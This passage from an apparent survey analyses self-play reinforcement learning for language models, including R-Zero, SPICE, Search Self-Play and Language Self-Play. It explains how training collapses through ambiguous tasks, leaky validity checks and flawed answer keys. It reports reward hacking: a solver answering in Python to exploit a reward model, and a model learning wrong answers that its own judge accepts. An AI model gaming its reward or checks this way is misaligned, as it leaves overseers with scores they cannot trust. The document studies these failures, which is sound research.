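Collapse can also happen without an agreement reward. Without the check, the proposer can submit programs whose output changes from run to run, such as the random-number puzzle described earlier. These programs can earn close to the highest average reward, so training pushes the proposer to write more of them, and they fill the pool. Grounding the solver's reward in real Python output doesn't prevent this. If Python printed a 3 on the run that set the answer key, training strengthens whatever reasoning happened to end in a 3. Over many such tasks, tracing a program carefully earns no more reward than guessing.

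Results on the tiny language support this account. Removing ambiguity was one of the main purposes of this twin task, and its expressions can't have ambiguous outputs. Without the check, the two grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy on it, while the same two combinations collapsed on Python. The comparison isn't perfect, since the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the solver started at 0.53 in the tiny language and at 0.14 on Python.

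### How much leakage it takes

Any check built in practice will be imperfect, so Pu and colleagues varied the strictness of theirs with a leak rate ε. The check admits every valid program and admits each invalid one with probability ε.

The effect appeared first in the training data. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between how often the solver's attempts agreed and how often they were right grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out puzzles of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%. The solver's reward had therefore become a poor guide to its accuracy long before accuracy fell sharply. Pu and colleagues think that valid tasks replayed from the pool kept the solver accurate until then, but they have no formal explanation.

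Their mixed benchmark, which averages the puzzles with easier questions and questions from outside the training domain, would have hidden the collapse from anyone comparing scores only with the untrained model. At a 40% leak the score was 0.329, slightly above the untrained model's 0.313, and it fell below its starting value only at 70% (0.305 against 0.316). But the run with the strict check reached 0.619, so about 95% of the gain was gone at a 40% leak. Gupta and Joshi report similar hidden damage from training without answer keys. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, while accuracy on a single try stayed flat or rose.

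The leak rate also understates how much bad material reaches the solver. If a share b of the proposals is invalid, then invalid tasks make up

εb / (1 − b + εb)

of those that pass. With ε = 0.4 and half of the proposals invalid, 29% of the admitted tasks are bad. If the proposer drifts until 90% are invalid, the figure is 78%, with no change in the check. At a 5% leak the same drift raises the bad share from 5% to 31%. This is the feedback that Pu and colleagues describe: bad tasks enter the pool, training on them shifts the proposer, and the proposer writes more of them. Even their "strict" setting probably lets a few unstable programs through, as the double run in Absolute Zero does.

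Checker errors do much less harm when the set of problems is fixed. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found that random errors mainly slow learning on such sets, as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. Their 8B model's average score stayed within one point of the clean run at inversion rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The confidence intervals allow larger losses.

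Pu and colleagues use the same measure as Rad and colleagues to argue that self-play tolerates less noise than training on fixed problems. The measure, J, is the rate at which a checker accepts good items minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. On fixed problems, learning should reverse only when J is negative. For the leaky admission check, J is 1 − ε, so a 40% leak gives 0.6, which is well above zero, yet accuracy collapsed. The conclusion is plausible, but the two papers' values of J aren't comparable. Rad and colleagues use J to describe how a checker marks answers, while Pu and colleagues use it to describe which tasks are admitted, and one bad task can spoil the marks of all sixteen attempts at it.

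The errors also differ in how long they last. Plesner and colleagues drew their errors afresh each time a problem came up, so a problem with inverted marks in one round usually had correct marks in the next. An ambiguous program in the pool stays ambiguous every time the solver sees it. Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests why self-play makes this worse. Random errors mostly slow learning, and flaws tied to particular problems gradually erode accuracy, but errors that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. In self-play, the proposer can make flawed problems more common, which a solver training on a fixed set can't do.

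### A leak that came late

Noisy training in the first steps might have caused the damage, so Pu and colleagues also tried relaxing the check later. They trained with the strict check for 150 steps and then let 5% of the invalid programs through. This run matched the strict one until step 400, but its accuracy on the puzzles was 0.420 at step 450, compared with 0.674 for the strict run, and 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686. They conclude that relaxing the check doesn't help even after the model has settled.

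In the sweep, a 5% leak from the first step barely lowered the score, yet here the same leak starting at step 150 lowered it by about 0.2. A late leak may do more harm because few valid tasks are arriving to dilute it, or the run that leaked from the start may have collapsed after its score was taken. The difference may also be chance. The published settings give one random seed for the draws that decide which invalid programs get through, and all the runs share those settings. If two runs at the same leak rate can end this far apart, the sweep can't place the threshold for collapse very precisely, and 20% to 40% is a rough guide at best.

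### Running out of new tasks

Even the healthy runs stopped improving. With the strict check and both roles grounded, the solver learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was supplying new tasks. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored tasks, and stalled after about step 440. Late in training, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool, which is roughly one new task per step for a solver that trains on eight per step.

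Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage mainly to the difficulty window, which requires a task to suit the solver's current level, rather than to the check. The share of proposals that qualified stayed flat for leak rates up to 20% and rose only in runs that had already collapsed, which they explain by the solver being weaker. The strict check also gave the best late scores on both measures, so accepting a few bad programs to enlarge the pool was not worthwhile. Pu and colleagues recommend a better curriculum or a regular supply of outside tasks instead. Absolute Zero would not run short in the same way, because its buffers have no difficulty window.

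### Does the check matter more than the reward?

On Python, for this model and these run lengths, the check mattered more than the reward. Removing the check ruined every run, while changing the reward made no visible difference. In the tiny language, the reward mattered more. With the check off, solvers scored by the interpreter held their starting accuracy, and those scored by agreement fell below it. Pu and colleagues reply that the tiny language doesn't need a separate check because its interpreter can't produce two outputs for the same program. That is a fair reply, but it narrows the claim to saying that each task needs a single definite answer and something has to guarantee it. Even when that condition holds, the solver's reward can still determine whether training collapses.

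A strict check is probably also not enough for a solver that is never told the right answer, since training without it has failed even on problems written by people, which have definite answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority-vote rewards for three Qwen models, of 1.7, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on a fixed set of mathematics problems. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested a range of rewards derived from a model's own outputs, including majority votes and measures of confidence. All of them raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. He and colleagues argue that such rewards reinforce whatever the model already tends to produce, and that the timing of the decline depends more on the starting model than on the details of the method. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the training set is large, the collapse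 happens by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps, so their agreement-scored solver may have been stable or may not yet have collapsed. The shortage of new tasks may also have helped, since He and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems avoids collapse. The rise from 0.14 to about 0.7 without any answer key also fits their account of sharpening. Qwen3-4B-Base could probably solve many of these puzzles before training, but unreliably, and agreement made its more frequent answers even more frequent.

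The claim that no reward can replace the check is based on tests of only a few rewards. On fixed problems, adding a little outside information to the reward has prevented collapse. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems was enough when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Pu and colleagues didn't test a mixed reward of this kind. It would not fix an ambiguous program, which has no correct answer to supply, but it might stop a solver from settling on the same wrong answer to a sound program.

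## R-Zero: maths questions answered by majority vote

Absolute Zero can run a program to find out what it returns, but most maths questions are written in ordinary English and can't be run. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to such questions without an outside answer key. The solver attempts each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the key. Most of the team worked at Tencent's AI lab in Seattle, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

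### How the loop works

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model, a proposer (which the paper calls the challenger) and a solver. In each round, the proposer first trains for five steps while the solver stays frozen and only answers questions. The proposer then writes 8,000 new questions, the solver labels them by majority vote, and the solver trains for fifteen steps on those that pass a filter.

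R-Zero prompts the proposer to write a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and to give the final answer. R-Zero doesn't use that answer as the key.

For each question, let p be the share of the ten attempts that give the most common answer. The proposer's reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − 0.5| − c)

where c is a penalty for repetition. If five of the ten attempts agree, the reward before the penalty is 1. If nine agree it is 0.2, and if all ten agree it is 0. Since the most common answer always has at least one vote, p can't fall below 0.1, and a question that draws ten different answers still earns 0.2. The formula has the same shape as the medium-difficulty reward in *Skill Self-Play*, but p measures how often the attempts agree, not how often they are right.

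R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by similar wording, using BLEU, a score of how many short runs of words two texts share. The penalty c for each question equals its group's share of the batch. If a quarter of the batch consists of variations on one sentence, each variation loses 0.25.

The filter keeps a question for the solver only if between three and seven of the ten attempts match the most common answer. The solver then earns a reward of 1 for matching that answer and 0 otherwise.

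Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a theoretical result that the distance between the current solver and the best possible one has a lower bound proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's chance of earning its reward. This bound is largest at p = 0.5. Since R-Zero's solver earns its reward by matching the vote, the "best possible" solver always matches the vote, whether or not the vote is right. The result supports the claim that the solver has the most to learn from evenly split questions, but it doesn't show that the solver learns correct answers from them.

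### Gains and label accuracy by round

On seven mathematics benchmarks, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 49.2 to 54.7. Two models derived from Llama gained between 2 and 3 points. Averages for the same runs differ by up to a point between the paper's tables.

Some of this gain doesn't depend on the proposer's reward. When Huang and colleagues trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer, the 8B model achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain and the 4B model about one third.

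They then followed the 4B model for a fourth round and used Gemini, Google's language model, to judge how often the voted answer was right. They did the same for a version in which one network plays both roles.

| Round | Score, two networks | Votes correct | Score, one shared network | Votes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
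| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the fourth round lost more than the second and third had gained. The shared network did worse throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

A separate check with GPT-4o, on 200 questions per round, found the majority votes more accurate, at 79%, 69% and 63% over the first three rounds. The two judges' figures differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact level is uncertain, but accuracy falls steeply in both. The questions also got harder. The solver from the end of round one answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's.

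Voting improves accuracy. In the first round, the untrained model's majority votes were right 79% of the time by GPT-4o's marking, while its single answers were right only 48% of the time. But the filter discards questions on which eight or more attempts agree, and votes on those questions are usually the most reliable.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline. A 0.6B model got worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving with 48.8% correct. The gap is smaller if each figure describes the labels that produced that checkpoint, because the 0.6B model would then have declined while training on the second round's labels, which were 53.4% correct. Those labels were still slightly more accurate than the ones on which the 4B model improved, so no single accuracy threshold fits both models. Huang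 and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a loss of variety from training only on self-generated questions.

### Two questions that split five to five

Huang and colleagues describe the filter as "implicit quality control", because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or that its label is unreliable.

- "How many zeros are there at the end of 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?"
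  The answer is 24. Twenty of the numbers are multiples of 5, and 25, 50, 75 and 100 each supply one extra 5. A solver that forgets the extra ones answers 20.
- The earlier question about two trains leaving a station.
  It doesn't give their directions, so the answer could be 20 km or 140 km.

Suppose that ten attempts at the zeros question split evenly between 24 and 20, and ten attempts at the trains question split evenly between 20 km and 140 km. The most common answer has five votes in both cases, so p is 0.5 and the proposer earns the maximum reward of 1 for each question, before any repetition penalty. Both questions pass the filter, in the middle of its range. The answer key then depends on how the code breaks ties. If it picks 24 for the zeros question, the solver learns something useful. Whichever answer it picks for the trains question, the solver learns to assume a direction that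 the question doesn't specify.

Filtering by agreement cannot separate these questions, because the filter uses only the number of votes for the most common answer, which is the same for both. Taking more attempts wouldn't help, since a thousand attempts could split 500 to 500 on both. Waiting for the solver to improve wouldn't help either. A better solver's attempts would agree on 24, but training on the trains question also produces agreement, because it rewards the attempts that made the same assumption as the answer key.

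A question with a missing condition usually has only a few sensible answers, and the lower limit of three votes misses such questions. If ten attempts give at most four different answers, at least one answer must get three or more votes, so the limit can only reject questions that draw five or more different answers. If each attempt at the trains question is equally likely to assume either direction, the filter admits the question 89% of the time, because the largest group then has between five and seven votes. But the filter rejects a sound question that the solver gets right once in ten tries if the nine wrong answers all differ.

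The proposer does write ambiguous questions. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a version of R-Zero's loop and printed a question about a farmer who plants apple trees in a field 30 metres long and 20 metres wide, in rows 5 metres apart with three trees each. The question doesn't say which way the rows run or whether there are rows along the edges, so 12, 15, 18 and 21 trees are all reasonable answers. They present it as a typical question from the proposer, not as a flawed one.

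They also used GPT-4.1 mini to look for questions without a definite answer among those that passed the filter in the fifth round. It flagged about 10% of them for the 4B model and 9% for the 8B model. They conclude that "solver disagreement cannot separate hard problems from ill-posed ones".

Huang and colleagues tested the filter by removing it. The 4B model's mathematics score fell by 1.7 points and its average on general reasoning benchmarks fell by 4.5, drops they attribute partly to ambiguous questions. But removing the filter also lets in questions that get the same answer on every attempt, and the experiment doesn't show which kind lowered the scores.

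### Old questions in new words

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero for five rounds. The 4B model's score peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, close to the untrained model's 42.6. The 8B model also declined but kept a good part of its gain.

They trace the decline to repeated questions that R-Zero's penalty misses. The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can return to a type of question that earned high rewards in an earlier round. It also compares only the wording. A puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits from their heads and legs shares few words with one about counting vehicles from their wheels, but both need the same pair of equations. The penalty fell during training while repetition across rounds rose. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three nearest earlier ones and judged 71% to be repeats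 at first and 84% by the end.

Li and colleagues change the proposer's reward to penalise a new question for being too close to any one earlier question that passed the filter, or to all of them on average. To measure closeness, a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and the system compares numerical summaries of the programs instead of the wording. The chicken and vehicle questions then give nearly the same program. The solver also trains on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions come from earlier rounds.

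With these changes, the 4B model improved over all five rounds and reached 52.6, and the 8B model reached 56.5. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered the 4B model's score by 3.0 points, removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1, and training the solver without old questions lowered it by 1.4. *R-Diverse* appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

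These results support Huang and colleagues' suggestion that wrong labels are not the only cause of the decline, because R-Diverse still takes its labels from majority votes. However, the old questions it replays keep their original labels. R-Zero's votes were more accurate in early rounds, so replay may also have improved the labels.

R-Diverse's memory penalty and coding model don't help with questions that have missing conditions. A new kind of ambiguous question would avoid the memory penalty and could still split the solver's attempts evenly. The coding model has to pick one interpretation when it turns such a question into a program, but R-Diverse never runs the programs to check the votes.

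### Blocking part of the vocabulary

Dineen and colleagues try to keep the proposer's output varied without changing its reward. For each batch, their method blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary (words and word fragments), except for a few symbols needed for formatting. Because the blocked set changes every time, the proposer can't easily settle on a fixed template.

Without blocking, almost all of the narrowing in the proposer's questions happened between the first and second rounds, and a word-overlap measure like the one in R-Zero's penalty didn't detect it. The questions also became too easy. Average agreement among the solver's attempts rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model, although the reward is highest at 0.5. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions passed the filter. Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary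 raised this to 17.6%.

The effect of blocking vocabulary on the solver depended on the model's size. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the 8B model scored 43.8 with a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, 39.4 under the standard loop and 38.9 before training. More than four fifths of the 4.4-point gain over the standard loop came from three sets of competition problems, where scores vary most between runs. The 4B model's score fell from 38.3 to 36.5 with the same blocking, but rose to 39.3 when only 15% was blocked.

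Variety also brought more flawed questions. Among the questions that passed the filter, the share without a definite answer rose from 9% to 21% for the 8B model and from 10% to 24% for the 4B model. The number of questions whose stated answer was correct rose from 163 to 325 for the 8B model but stayed about the same for the 4B model. This difference may be why only the 8B model gained from the stronger blocking.

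Dineen and colleagues also tested the questions outside the loop. They had GPT-5 mini solve the questions from the 8B runs and kept those where its answer matched the stated one, between 20% and 31% of each set. A fresh 4B model trained on the filtered varied set scored 41.3, against 38.2 for one trained on the filtered standard set, so the variety was still useful after a stronger model had removed most of the wrong answers.

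Unlike R-Zero, this version of the loop trains the solver on the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority vote. For the standard 8B proposer, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 81% in the first round to 38% in the fifth. In one printed example, a jug takes 30 seconds to fill with 6 litres of water, and the question asks how many litres flow in two minutes. The proposer answers 4, the number of times the jug fills, while all ten solver attempts give the correct answer of 24. A majority vote would have corrected the answer key, and the filter would then have dropped the question as too easy.

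Dineen and colleagues write that such questions earn the proposer the maximum reward. But their printed formula gives these questions a reward of zero, because agreement is complete. The reward would also be zero if the formula measured agreement with the proposer's wrong answer. The examples are therefore good evidence of wrong answer keys, but not that the proposer is rewarded for them.

Other researchers have kept the half-split target. *Learning What to Practice* (September 2026) uses R-Zero's agreement reward and its repetition penalty. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement between the most common answers of several versions of the solver. The trains question could earn this reward too, if some versions usually assume that the trains travel in the same direction and others that they travel in opposite directions.

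### Paying only for tasks that pass a check

*Skill Self-Play*, from July 2026, still aims for tasks that are solved half the time, but rewards its proposer only for valid ones. The system gives the proposer a "skill" for part of its work. A skill is a package of rules, hints and examples for one type of task, along with programs called validators that test whether a task of that type is sound. The system revises, drops and adds skills during training.

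To count as valid, a task written with a skill must have the right format and pass the skill's validators, and the solver's attempts must have a single most common answer that matches the proposer's. The proposer also writes some tasks without a skill to keep the range of tasks wide, and these skip the validators.

The strength of this check depends on the domain. One of the two domains is logic puzzles, where a set of clues determines who lives in which house and what they own. A program tests whether each puzzle has exactly one solution. A puzzle that lacks a necessary clue has several solutions, so the program rejects it regardless of how often the solver's attempts agree. The trains question needed this kind of test, which is possible for logic puzzles because every clue has a precise meaning that a program can process.

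The other domain is tool calling, where the solver reads a request and must produce the right function call with the right arguments. No program can establish that the request has only one correct reading, so the filter relies heavily on the match with the proposer's answer, which removes many ambiguous tasks but not all. Suppose a task has two equally likely readings, the proposer's answer follows one of them, and the solver makes ten attempts. A five-five tie fails because there is no single most common answer, but the task passes if six or seven attempts follow the proposer's reading. This happens 32% of the time, whereas R-Zero's filter would admit such a task 89% of the time.

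None of the main ablations in *Skill Self-Play* removes only the validity condition. The closest comparisons are in tool calling with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2 |
| Self-play without skills, filtering tasks after the proposer writes them | 64.1 |
| Skills fixed at their starting versions | 64.4 |
| Full system | 66.7 |

The version without skills still filters its tasks, so its 2.6-point deficit doesn't measure the value of filtering. Adding the starting skills, with their hints and validators, improved it by only 0.3 points. Most of the advantage appeared when the system could update the skills during training, but an update can change the hints, examples and validators together, so the result doesn't isolate the validators' effect either.

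Differences were larger where the model couldn't write valid tasks without help. Mistral's open model Ministral-3-8B gained 0.1 points from self-play without skills and 42.9 with them. *Skill Self-Play* attributes the difference to a lack of valid tasks to train on. In logic puzzles, the domain with the strictest check, self-play without skills produced too few valid puzzles to train on, so there is no such comparison.

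## Instructions and search questions: learned judges and source documents

R-Zero can count votes because its questions have short answers that either match or don't. But people also ask language models for explanations, plans and letters, where two good replies may not share a single sentence. Some researchers therefore use a learned judge, a language model that scores each reply. Others keep to short answers but take the answer key from outside the model, showing the proposer a document or a known answer that they hide from the solver.

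### Rewarding the proposer for low scores

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, trained Meta's small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on instructions it wrote itself. The same network acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes several instructions, the solver writes several replies to each, and a reward model scores every reply. The proposer's reward for an instruction is −V, where V is the average score of the replies to it. The solver's reward for each reply is that reply's score, which training compares with V.

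Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, −V has no cut-off for tasks that every attempt fails, so the proposer does best with instructions that nobody can follow well. In LSP-Zero, the simplest version of the system, the only restraint is a penalty on both roles for drifting too far from the starting model. Kuba and colleagues credit this penalty with keeping the proposer from writing meaningless text.

In some runs the penalty didn't stop the game from eventually turning into "adversarial nonsense". Kuba and colleagues give no examples of the nonsensical instructions, but they describe how the solver exploited a reward model from the OpenAssistant project by answering most instructions in Python, even when code clearly didn't help.

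They then added a quality term. A frozen copy of the starting model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, one point per criterion met. Two criteria concern the instruction (the task is identifiable, and the wording is clear, specific and well structured), and five concern the reply. The solver earns this rating on top of its score. The proposer earns −V + Q, where Q is the average rating of the replies.

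A meaningless instruction now lowers the proposer's score. But most of Q depends on the replies, so the proposer scores highest when the frozen model rates the replies well and the reward model rates them badly. This can happen because the instruction is subtly hard or because one of the two judges is wrong.

None of the seven criteria covers whether the task is possible. After 1,000 iterations, one instruction called for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank of air. The wording is clear and specific, so it should earn both points for instructions. The solver replied that this might be impossible but offered a design anyway, claiming that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times surface pressure, when it is about eleven times. After 1,500 iterations, an instruction called for a new programming language that combined Python and Haskell and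 could compile, in under 1,000 characters. The proposer seems to have made its instructions harder mainly by adding conditions.

Kuba and colleagues measured how often each trained model's replies beat the original Llama's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Starting point | Before self-play | Without the quality term | With the quality term |
|---|---|---|---|
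| Original Llama model | 33.3% (against itself) | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| The same model after ordinary reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a win rate near 40% has a margin of error of about three points. The half-point difference in the first row is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the 3.1-point difference in the second is suggestive at best. Much of the gain in the second row came from Vicuna, a set of open-ended questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Results got worse on Koala, whose instructions resemble what people type into a chatbot. Kuba and colleagues suspect that the proposer's orderly style caused the decline.

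These runs also used a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which Kuba and colleagues found very reliable. With the OpenAssistant model, higher rewards had not led to better AlpacaEval scores for any method. Because the reward model changed, the comparison doesn't test whether the quality term stops the Python exploit. They report that training with the term could continue "effectively, indefinitely", but they published only final win rates.

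### Why a judge should answer first

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies the learned judge without a proposer. The questions come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems with known answers. In each round, Qwen3-4B writes four answers to each of 128 questions, then judges them without an answer key. Training makes the answers it accepted more likely than the ones it rejected. Zhou uses the correct answers only to measure the results. To keep accuracy low, the model has to answer without reasoning first.

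After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The model had learned to write wrong answers that its own judge accepted.

Zhou argues that a judge shown an answer rates how plausible it looks, not whether it is correct. Suppose an answer to the earlier question about primes below 30 lists 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 and counts nine. Every number listed is prime and the count matches the list, so a judge that checks only what is written finds no mistake. A judge that first made its own list would probably include 2 and get ten. Training on the first judge's verdicts favours wrong answers in which it finds no mistakes.

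Zhou also works out how large the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy can get. If a is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

gap = (1 − a)f − am,

which can never exceed 1 − a. With accuracy near 20%, the limit is about 80 percentage points, and the observed gap was 73.5. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the gap only 8.6 points. This is bad news for self-play, because a proposer that earns more for harder tasks pushes accuracy down and so raises the limit. Zhou's questions were fixed, however, so the experiment doesn't show how far a proposer would push it.

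Using other judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou had several models judge the same answers and counted how many wrong ones each accepted before and after self-play.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

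When Zhou trained the model against the panel of three judges, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the effect appeared in only three of five runs.

The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when its prompt told it to solve the problem itself before scoring. Requiring it to write down its own answer first and accept only a match cut that to 1.2%, even though it could still see the answer it was judging. The judge solves 93% of these problems by itself, so if it works independently, it should make the same mistake as the answer it is judging at most 7% of the time.

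The order of steps may be only part of the explanation. Zhou limited the ordinary judge to 256 tokens (words or word fragments). In the Gemma repeat, the judge that solved the problem first had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode switched on, so it could also reason at greater length.

A judge that answers before grading also has to be able to solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks by letting a judge pick its favourite of sixteen programs and measuring the gap between its approval rate and the pass rate on hidden tests. Committing to a solution first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. In self-play, the proposer looks for tasks that the solver often fails, and a judge of the same strength will often fail them too.

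The method also needs short answers that a program can compare, so it can't score the submarine design. It doesn't fix ambiguous questions either. On the two-trains problem, the judge would settle on 20 km or 140 km and reject every attempt that made the other assumption.

### SPICE: a document the solver never sees

A document can supply the answer key, so the model doesn't have to invent one. In *SPICE*, a system from Meta, one network again plays both roles, but only the proposer reads a passage, of up to about 6,000 tokens. It writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The question is either multiple choice with four options or asks for a short answer of a fixed type, such as a whole number. An ordinary program then compares the solver's answer with the key. The passages come from 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half general.

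Hiding the passage is meant to fix two weaknesses of self-play that uses no outside material. A model that writes both questions and answers from memory trains on its own mistakes. If the proposer and solver know the same things, the proposer also has trouble finding questions that are hard for the solver.

The proposer's reward is

r = exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02),

which is highest, at 1, when half of the eight attempts succeed. Two successes earn 0.82 and one earns 0.37. If no attempt succeeds, the proposer still earns 0.04, slightly more than under the difficulty reward, while a question in the wrong format costs it 0.1.

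The prompt requires the proposer to solve its own question, make sure it has exactly one correct answer, and include everything the solver needs. But the system checks only that the question has the right format. No program or second model confirms that the answer follows from the passage, and *SPICE* doesn't report how often the answer keys were right. The passage makes invented answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

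In one printed question, the answer comes straight from the passage but is slightly wrong. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun, 149,600,000 km. The proposer invents a planet with a moon the size of ours, 374,000 km away, that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, and asks roughly how far away the star is. The answer key says 149,600,000 km, but the numbers in the question give about 149,708,000 km because the proposer rounded the moon's distance. The error does no harm in multiple choice, where the other options are far off. If the question had asked for a whole number, the program would have rejected a correct calculation.

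A question can also be hard only because the solver can't see the passage it is based on. Suppose the passage mentions the name of the author's cat, and the proposer asks for it with four options. The answer key is correct, but the solver can only guess. If the solver gets eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is 0.68, compared with a maximum of 0.91 for a question that the solver gets right half the time. The prompt tells the proposer to avoid single facts and ask for several steps of reasoning, but the reward doesn't distinguish between reasoning and guessing.

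*SPICE* raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eleven benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9. In a separate comparison, the model reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Removing the documents removes both the hidden information and the source of the answer key, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. When a stronger, fixed 32B model wrote the questions from the same documents, the solver reached only 43.0, which suggests that training the proposer also helps.

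### Search Self-Play: starting from the answer

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to models that use a search engine. It reverses the usual order by starting from an answer, such as "Castle Drogo", drawn from 50,000 answers in public question datasets. The proposer searches a copy of Wikipedia for facts about the answer and writes a question that leads to it. The solver sees only the question and may search for up to ten rounds. A language model then judges whether the solver's answer means the same as the original answer.

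The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the success rate over five attempts, so a question that every attempt fails earns the full reward of 1. The robot-arm system of Plappert and colleagues also rewards tasks that the solver fails, but it has proof that each task can be done. A search question has an answer, but the question might not lead to it. Lu and colleagues note that the proposer could win by writing incorrect questions.

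They therefore test whether the evidence supports the answer. Simple rules first reject questions that are empty or very short, contain the answer, or came from a proposer that never searched. A model that can't search then receives the question and everything the proposer found, and the question passes only if this model gives the expected answer. By default this model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is larger than most of the models they train, so the system gets some help from a stronger model.

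Adding unrelated documents to the test helps catch questions that make sense only alongside the proposer's documents. A proposer that has read five biographies can ask, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" A model given only those five documents can answer easily, but a solver searching all of Wikipedia can't know which five people the question means. When the test includes other people's biographies, the intended answer may no longer be the earliest. Lu and colleagues compared several versions using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first row of the table shows the average of the model's scores before training.

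| Version | Single-fact questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No evidence test | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Evidence test, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Evidence test, 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Evidence test, 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Evidence test, 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the evidence test, self-play produced almost no improvement. On single-fact questions, every version with the test gained at least nine points over the untrained model. The benefit of unrelated documents is less clear. As their number grows, scores on multi-step questions fall, rise and fall again, and with seven documents they are below where they started. Lu and colleagues attribute the last drop to confusion during the test, but some of the variation is probably chance, and they chose four documents because that number scored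 best.

The test rejected almost every question at the start of training and about half by the end. Since a rejected question gets no reward, the proposer learns only from those that pass. When Lu and colleagues instead penalised each rejected question by 0.1, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The solver's reward kept rising because it was training on a stock of old questions and overfitting to them.

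Absolute Zero and SPICE also penalise invalid tasks, but neither reports this collapse. This may be because both subtract the average reward before each update, whereas Search Self-Play trains its proposer on the raw reward. When every question in a batch is rejected, subtracting the average cancels the penalty, but the raw reward pushes the proposer away from all those questions without indicating which ones would be better.

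### Missing conditions, other right answers and giveaway clues

When the solver can't see the source passage, the proposer may leave out a condition the solver needs. Suppose a passage says that two trains both head north, and the proposer asks how far apart they are after an hour without mentioning the direction. The answer key, 20 km, depends on that missing direction. The only safeguard in *SPICE* is the instruction to write self-contained questions. In Search Self-Play, the model that tests the question reads the same passage and fills in the missing condition, so the question passes. The question about the earliest-born person has the same problem, and unrelated documents help only if one of them happens to contradict the intended answer.

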